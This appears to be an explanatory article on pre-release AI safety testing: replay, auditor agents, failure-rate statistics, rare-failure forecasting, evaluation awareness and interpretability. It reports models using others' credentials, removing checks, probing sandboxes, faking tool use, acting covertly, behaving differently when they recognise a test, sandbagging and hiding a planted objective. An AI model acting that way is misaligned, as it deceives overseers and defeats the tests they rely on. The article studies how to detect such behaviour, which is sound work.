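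Agents are harder to replay because what they do depends on files, servers and other software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and guessed which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

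Replay can only use conversations people had with the previous model. If a new model can do a company's bookkeeping and the old one couldn't, those conversations contain few requests for it. Williams and colleagues also excluded some conversations from their ChatGPT forecasts, including those from business accounts and those with attached files.

### Auditor agents

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic, or too harmful to wait for. OpenAI searches for these with auditor agents, which are AI agents given a lot of computing time. An auditor changes the task or its environment, observes what the tested model does, and adapts its next attempt.

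The audits produce a collection of cases. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user. When a case reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the case and builds a new fixed test from it.

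Anthropic relies more on this kind of search. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, calls the automated behavioural audit the company's main broad test. For that model, released in April 2026, the audit consisted of 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, some with real computer tools in a sandbox. Anthropic scores each kind of behaviour from 1 to 10. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same set of summaries, gives Mythos Preview's score for misaligned behaviour as about 1.4, where 1 is best.

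If every session scored either 1 or 10, an average of 1.4 would mean that about 4.4% of sessions, or roughly a hundred, got the worst possible score. Hundreds of sessions with trivial faults could produce the same average, so the distribution of scores matters more than the mean.

The scores also don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic has made public, the auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach. It often does this after the tested model refuses, when a user might give up. The scores therefore depend on the auditor's skill and persistence, but they are still useful for comparing two models tested by the same auditor.

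Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). The company again used the automated audit, although its own measurements suggest that the model often recognises when it is being tested (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a risky request, an earlier Opus model answers it, so auditing the underlying model alone doesn't cover everything a user will encounter. Anthropic has supplemented its audits with reports from staff who tried a model early, monitoring of internal use, and a review of the training data.

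An auditor that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Anthropic has said that test scenarios can vary in so many ways that no single research team can explore them all. Researchers can estimate what an audit misses by deliberately training a similar model to misbehave and checking whether the audit catches it, though a planted fault may well be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such exercises don't yet strongly support developers' claims about how reliable their tests are. Anthropic had relied on such a claim when it concluded that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it riskier.

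### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model passes all of $n$ independent tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would have happened less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound. After 10,000 clean trials it is 3 in 10,000, which sounds low, but a popular chatbot might have 100 million conversations a day:

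| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The model may never fail, but the test results can't establish that. Whether the bound is good enough depends on how serious the failure is. Most companies could tolerate 30,000 rude replies a day, but not 30,000 usable nerve agent recipes.

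The calculation also assumes that the developer draws the test inputs at random from the same mix as real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in a language that the test designers don't speak, and the model fails in a tenth of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 failures a day. If the test contains none of these conversations, the model will pass all 10,000 trials, and the developer will quote a bound less than a third of the true rate. More trials of the same kind would make the error larger, and after a million clean trials the quoted bound would be over 300 times too low.

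Repeating questions can mislead in a similar way. If a developer asks a hundred questions a hundred times each, it gets 10,000 answers but has sampled only a hundred of the things people ask. The model could fail badly on up to 3% of questions and still have a reasonable chance of passing. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Fixed test sets and auditor agents don't meet the sampling condition, because their inputs are deliberately unlike ordinary use. Passing thousands of unusually hard cases may be better evidence than passing thousands of ordinary ones, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much better. Replay comes closest to meeting the condition.

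### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording only whether a model passed or failed discards information. A tester who tries two prompts once each may get two refusals, even though one prompt would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in probability to forecast failures that never occurred in testing.

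A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can measure it by collecting many answers to the same prompt and counting the bad ones. With much less computation, they can choose one harmful sentence and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. This second method can measure a chance of one in a million without a million attempts, but it leaves out other wordings with the same meaning.

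Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. A developer with 1,000 test prompts can estimate $Q(100)$ and, roughly, $Q(1{,}000)$, but needs to know $Q(100{,}000)$ or beyond. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century, suggests a pattern for the far end of the distribution:

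$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

Here $C$ and $k$ are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of prompt. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor, so plotting $-\log Q$ against $n$ with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts should multiply it by two thirds. For one prompt in 10,000 it falls to about 2.67, a probability of 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 to about 1.78, or 1.7%. The developer can therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to elicit the behaviour about once in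 sixty attempts, despite never having seen the model fail.

Even if no single prompt is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. With one attempt at each of $n$ prompts, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

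Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

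The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

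In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected actual answers instead of calculating the probability of one sentence, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in cases where the misaligned choice had never been the more likely one in the test, and developers would most need a forecast in those cases.

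*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. It estimates the risk of 30% of them and uses the results to model the worst case among the other 70%. This is further evidence that the approach works when the unseen prompts resemble the tested ones.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a day's 100 million conversations would span five orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. The forecast doesn't account for attackers, who change their approach when they see what a real model refuses.

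### Does the result carry over?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The same gap appeared before chatbots, in the hospital sepsis tool made by the medical software company Epic. Using antibiotic prescriptions as an input helped the tool pick out the right patients in old records, but doctors who prescribe antibiotics already suspect an infection, so an alert based on the prescription gives them no new warning. The test was therefore unrealistic even though it used real patient data, because the tool was meant to warn doctors early.

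Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts of language models' behaviour unusually directly, by comparing them with what happened after release. They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the most recent model, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

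OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as chance would give. Replay's forecasts of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five. So a test made entirely of known hard cases can be a poor guide to whether users will see more or less of a problem, even when all the cases come from real use.

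Replay did less well against the assumption that rates would not change. It gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but it wasn't better on average. Many of the rates had barely moved since the previous model, so the assumption was hard to beat. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model differs a lot from the old one, and a developer can't know in advance where the differences will be.

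The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the test software, which kept the model and conversations the same as in real use. Much of the error remained, so that part came from differences between the test software and the product. With perfect test software, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the likely main cause.

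Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI didn't know about it before release. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their automated search on replayed conversations for that model. This is encouraging, but it is a single case examined in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An independent auditor could learn something from such forecasts, but would be at a real disadvantage to the developer.

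Fixed tests may also be better for comparing models than for predicting rates in production. OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test also tended to do better in production, even though the rates in the two settings differed.

Many tests consist of a single prompt and a single answer, which Anthropic's November paper identifies as a particular weakness. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is compatible with Anthropic's point, because the replays often started in the middle of a long conversation and so weren't single-prompt tests in Anthropic's sense. Williams and colleagues were also estimating average rates in ordinary traffic, where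 determined attackers are presumably rare. Still, replaying one turn can't show how far a patient user would have got with the new model, because the old model wrote the earlier replies.

Length matters even more for agents. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks but in almost 10% of tasks with a thousand steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring access for some staff.

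## What happens when a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model behaves much the same in a test as in ordinary use. A model that can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently in each. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside organisation that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model had so often said it was being tested.

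A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. The result is misleading only if the model behaves differently because it recognised the test, and researchers find such changes much harder to measure than whether the model recognises or mentions the test.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask where it came from. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, using those from a pool of twenty that worked best for that model. Most of the twenty asked directly whether the conversation was a test, but a few were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. Each transcript's score,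 from 0 to 1, was the share of questions that the model answered with "test".

AUROC, the measure used to summarise the scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest had the highest AUROC.

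These numbers depend a good deal on the transcripts used. Needham and colleagues, who introduced this kind of benchmark in 2025, got 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They also found that models too often classified transcripts as tests. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving all six, and every judge rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. A researcher who compares tests of one model with real conversations from another may therefore be measuring writing style as well as awareness. Having the judging model rewrite up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the difference. The same problem may affect replay, where a new model continues a conversation that another model began.

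Recognition is also not a simple yes or no. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts of a standard programming benchmark, it nearly always answered that they came from a test. But when they asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure performance, it nearly always chose the practical task.

Open models mostly do worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on 500 chat transcripts, and 24 beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human reviewers. Post-training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in weights added only about 0.07. Letting a model reason in writing first made no reliable difference.

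Some of these models were recognising a prompt's format rather than whether it was a test. Test questions tend to be tidy and are often multiple-choice, while real users write in many different ways. Nayan and colleagues therefore also used prompts in which both tests and real requests came in either style. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 on the ordinary transcripts to 0.508.

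Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked at the reasons six small models gave for their guesses about whether they were being tested. In models with under 5 billion weights, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest models, with around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, because these models more often named a particular benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. Improving a test's format may therefore fool a small model but is unlikely to be enough to fool a large one.

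### Counting remarks about tests

In their own reports, developers usually count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The rates vary widely. Li and colleagues recount that Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. The two sets of tasks were quite different, so the gap doesn't show that one group of models is more aware than the other.

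OpenAI also tracks a wider category it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the task is a test. Metagaming became more common in o3 and newer OpenAI models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities, which is another unintended effect of training. The trend seems to be continuing, since Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

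Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives at best a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. Models that don't reason in writing almost never mention a test, but they may still recognise one. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

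### Looking for a signal inside

With access to a model's internal activity, researchers can look for recognition that the model doesn't express. Heidari and colleagues did this in six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They took sixteen pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the difference in internal activity:

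$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[\,a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\,\right]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces at the last token of prompt $x$. The further a new prompt's activity lies along the direction $v$, the more the prompt resembles real use. Such a detector is called a probe. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But the chats and questions also differ in style, so some of this separation may again come from recognising a format.

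The models' answers rarely mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to the honesty test from each model, and another language model found no hint of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Most of the answers that did contain a hint were to prompts that the probe did not rate as test-like. The rank correlation between these hints and the probe's ratings never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated at least as strongly. Either the models recognise many tests without showing it in their answers, or the probe is measuring something that has little to do with awareness in the ordinary sense.

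An intervention partly supports the first reading. When the researchers pushed the activity of four models towards the "test" end of the direction, the models' answers scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher for awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction affects what models write about tests, even if it poorly predicts when they will write it.

Heidari's team could also follow two of the models through training, because Olmo 3's developers publish checkpoints from each stage. The probe could already separate tests from real chats after pretraining. It separated them better after training on example answers, and about equally well after later stages. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with some hint of test awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 6.1% in the final reasoning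 model. Pretraining text includes plenty of exams and benchmarks, so a developer would have trouble keeping the distinction out of a model altogether.

### When awareness would distort a result

Suppose a model recognises a share $h$ of tests, and also mistakes a share $f$ of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves at a rate $a$ when it suspects a test and at a rate $u$ when it doesn't. The test then measures $ha + (1-h)u$, while the true rate in use is $fa + (1-f)u$. Subtracting one from the other gives

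$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in test} = (h-f)(u-a)$$

The error is large only if the model both suspects a test much more often during tests than during real use and behaves differently when it suspects one. This assumes that the model either suspects a test or doesn't, with no degrees in between, and that the test is otherwise just like real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 2% of test runs and 8% of real conversations. The developer will find the problem but underestimate it by a factor of four. If the model instead recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, one-eightieth of the real rate. If it recognised every test, no number of test runs would reveal the misbehaviour. None of the 12 models in EvalDetectBench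 came close to perfect recognition, though they didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

How far $u$ and $a$ differ is an experimental question, and one way to approach it is to tell the model outright. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, with different notes in front of them. Refusals rose by these amounts, in percentage points, compared with no note:

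| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and the AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag that marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This conversation is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The rise was 10.6 points for harmful requests in English and 14.4 on average in the other languages. All four models became more cautious, mostly where caution was appropriate.

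A comparison by Nayan and colleagues complicates this apparent evidence that safety tests make models look safer than they are. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. Apparently any note that makes the stakes sound serious can have this effect, even if the model isn't performing for an examiner. Calling the situation hypothetical increased compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

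Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it infer this. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post covering 32,000 responses from six models, found that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than anything the models wrote about being in a test.

### Changing what the model believes

The experiment that raised the most concern came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Schoen and colleagues trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the person it works for. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% over the training, while the rate at which o3 showed awareness of a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also describes a doubling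 in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The training may therefore have taught o3 more about recognising honesty tests than about being honest.

After training, o3 showed awareness of being tested in 4.5% of runs. If the rates of awareness and covert action cover the same kinds of task, those runs account for at most about 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell, even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them. The rest must come from training that worked as intended, or from recognition that o3 didn't put in writing. Silent recognition is hard to dismiss because remarks and internal signals were only weakly related in Heidari's models.

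*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues edited models' reasoning, adding or removing passages in which the model notes that it may be in a test, and that this changed how often the models acted covertly. Awareness of being tested therefore did affect their behaviour, but it is still unclear how much of the fall in covert action it explains.

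*Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, a 2026 paper by Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff, reports that adding and removing such passages in open reasoning models had small effects at most. The two results don't have to conflict, because OpenAI's models had been trained differently and the tasks were different. Recognising a test matters more when an agent has an opportunity to conceal something than when a model is answering a question. Editing the text may also leave a model's internal estimate of its situation unchanged, in which case small effects would show only that the written remark has little influence on behaviour.

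Intervening on internal activity avoids that last problem. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed a direction that distinguished tests from conversations. Remarks about tests fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, depending on the intervention, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, again according to Longterm Wiki. This is strong evidence, for a commercial model, that a clean score depended partly on the model's awareness of being tested. But Sonnet 4.5 still behaved well more than 90% of the time, and interfering with a network's activity can affect more than its recognition of tests. Abdelnabi and Salem steered several models in a similar way in 2025 and found that the effect on safety varied between models in both direction and size.

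Comparing runs in which a model remarks that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't is weaker evidence that suspicion changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control a simulated robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The most obvious hazards may both look staged and be the easiest to refuse, which would produce the same gap even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse, but it poured anyway after deciding that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

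### Worse in the test than in real use

In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' results on a test called Respecting Warnings with the models' behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of the coding agent Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six behaved worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect them to behave better.

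The models distinguished tests from real cases, mentioning a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it guessed instead that the test was about prompt injection, the rate was only 22.8%. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in the material an agent reads, and the right response is to ignore them.

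Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. A test built to provoke a failure is also likely to be harder than a typical real case, which could explain some of the gap even if the models didn't recognise the test. The comparison between guesses avoids this problem because it stays within the test. Its milder weakness is that the warnings that looked most like planted instructions may have been the hardest to judge anyway.

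For these models, $a$ is higher than $u$ in the formula, so the test overstates how often they misbehave. The direction of the error probably depends on how obvious the desired answer is. Any model that recognises a test about nerve agents can work out that it should refuse. An AI agent that finds a suspicious warning in a log file has to guess what the examiner wants, and if it guesses wrong, it loses marks it would have earned by simply doing the task.

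### Failing on purpose

Developers also test whether a model is *able* to do dangerous things, such as break into a network, and a low score can justify lighter safeguards. A model that recognised such a test could deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's Risk Report considers whether a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring, and notes that people could also instruct it to sandbag, as Business Standard reports.

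A poor result alone doesn't show that a model is sandbagging. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote in his weekly newsletter that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the model were holding back, that would matter a great deal, because developers increasingly use such models for safety work. But a low score could equally mean that the tasks are hard, that the software around the model suited it badly, or that the model took some tasks for requests it should refuse. The claim that Astra underperformed doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the model did it intentionally.

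Crude sandbagging is fairly easy to detect. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A model that gets only 10 right can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. A cleverer model would be harder to detect because it would score about 25, or match its weaker predecessor's score.

Further training is a better check, because models regain suppressed knowledge much faster than they learn a new subject, as O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments showed. If a model's score rises sharply after training on a handful of worked examples, it probably already had the ability. This check is practical when the developer has correct answers to train on. Most open-ended research tasks lack them, so it is more promising to compare the model's performance on those tasks with its performance on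 tasks of similar difficulty that are unrelated to safety.

### What a recognised test is still good for

Evaluation awareness can bias a test in either direction, so developers can't apply one standard correction, though tests are still useful. Models refuse more when someone announces a safety test, and Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of the test. The bias went the other way for OpenAI's six models. Absolute figures therefore need caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open models, states that its model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure measures Beam under Reflection's test conditions, and a shift of ten points in ordinary use would be consistent with what Garg's team saw.

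Rankings look sturdier, since OpenAI's comparison still put the models in roughly the right order. But this is one test and six models from one company, and it is easy to construct a case where the ranking fails. Suppose two models each mistake 10% of real conversations for tests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it recognises | 90% | 30% |
| Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | 2% | 5% |
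| Misbehaviour when it doesn't | 10% | 6% |
| Rate in the test | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Rate in real use | 9.2% | 5.9% |

Model A looks twice as safe but is considerably worse. Rankings are most reliable when the models recognise tests about equally often and respond to them similarly. Developers most want to compare a new model with its predecessor, but newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, so apparent improvements in these comparisons most need checking.

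The formula also suggests a way to remove the error, which is to make the model suspect a test exactly as often in the test as in real use. Then $h - f$ is zero and so is the error, however differently the model behaves when suspicious. Replaying real conversations comes close to meeting this condition. Williams and colleagues found that models remarked on tests about as often in their replays as in production, which was not true of traditional tests. Anthropic has also begun to build test scenarios from real internal transcripts.

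Tests of agents are harder to keep realistic. OpenAI warns that small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can let an agent detect a replay, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

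## What can be learned by looking inside a model

If developers could read a model's aims from its internals, it would matter much less whether the model detected that it was being tested. Interpretability research tries to make this possible by studying what a model represents and why it acts as it does. Its methods can all mislead, and the best evidence on how far to trust them comes from audits of models in which someone had planted a fault.

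### Why having the weights is not enough

Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. Reading one per second would take about 2,200 years and reveal almost nothing, because a weight has no meaning by itself. For example, if two weights multiply a signal one after the other, weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 6. Only the combination matters, and in a real model every weight takes part in an enormous number of combinations.

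A model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output, is more informative but just as hard to read one number at a time. Networks can represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, by giving each concept a direction. With only two numbers, "cat", "dog" and "bird" could have the directions

$$(1,\ 0),\qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

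A text about a dog and a bird would produce their sum, (−1, 0), and neither number alone would show which animals were in it. If the text also mentioned a cat, the sum would be (0, 0), the same as for a text with no animals. The scheme works only because few of the possible concepts are present at once.

Developers can trace every multiplication behind an answer, but the trace covers only that one input. To predict the answers to other inputs, they need a shorter description of what the arithmetic does, and for most behaviour nobody has one. Pope and Belrose's white-box argument is about changing a network, which doesn't require such a description.

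### Probes, dictionaries, steering and comparison

A linear probe, like the one Heidari and colleagues used to look for test awareness, takes the internal activity at one layer, a list of numbers $a$, and returns a score for one concept:

$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

The researcher collects examples of, for instance, honest and dishonest answers, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the two groups get different scores. If the layer has 8,000 numbers and there are fewer than 8,000 examples, some choice of $w$ and $b$ will nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples they left out of the fitting. A probe that passes this test may still be detecting a coincidence, such as a difference in formatting, or information that the model holds but doesn't use.

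Another problem is that even an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

To train a probe, a researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used to find the villain component in GPT-4o, doesn't have this limitation. It describes the activity as a sum of a few components from a very large dictionary. In a common version,

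$$f = \max(0,\ W_e a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f$$

where $f$ lists the strength of each component and $\hat{a}$ is the activity rebuilt from them. Training adjusts $W_e$, $W_d$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few components are active at a time. A person or a language model then labels each component by looking at the texts that activate it most. These labels can be wrong, and the researcher never sees what the rebuilt activity leaves out. The dictionary may also lack a component for something the model learned after researchers built the dictionary.

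Steering adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to a model's internal activity $a$, so that $a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$. Researchers then compare the model's answers with and without the change. This gives evidence about causes, which a probe can't because it only reads the activity. But strong steering can produce answers that the unaltered model would never give, so a confession from a steered model may be false.

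Researchers can also give a model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and compare its internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues (2025) gave such differences to an AI agent, which identified the subject of the fine-tuning far better than agents that could only prompt the model. The differences are easiest to interpret when the training was narrow. A commercial model's post-training changes thousands of things at once, so one dangerous change could easily go unnoticed.

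### Audits where someone knew the answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers had taught the model that reward models, the networks that score answers in reinforcement learning, had certain biases. For example, they supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

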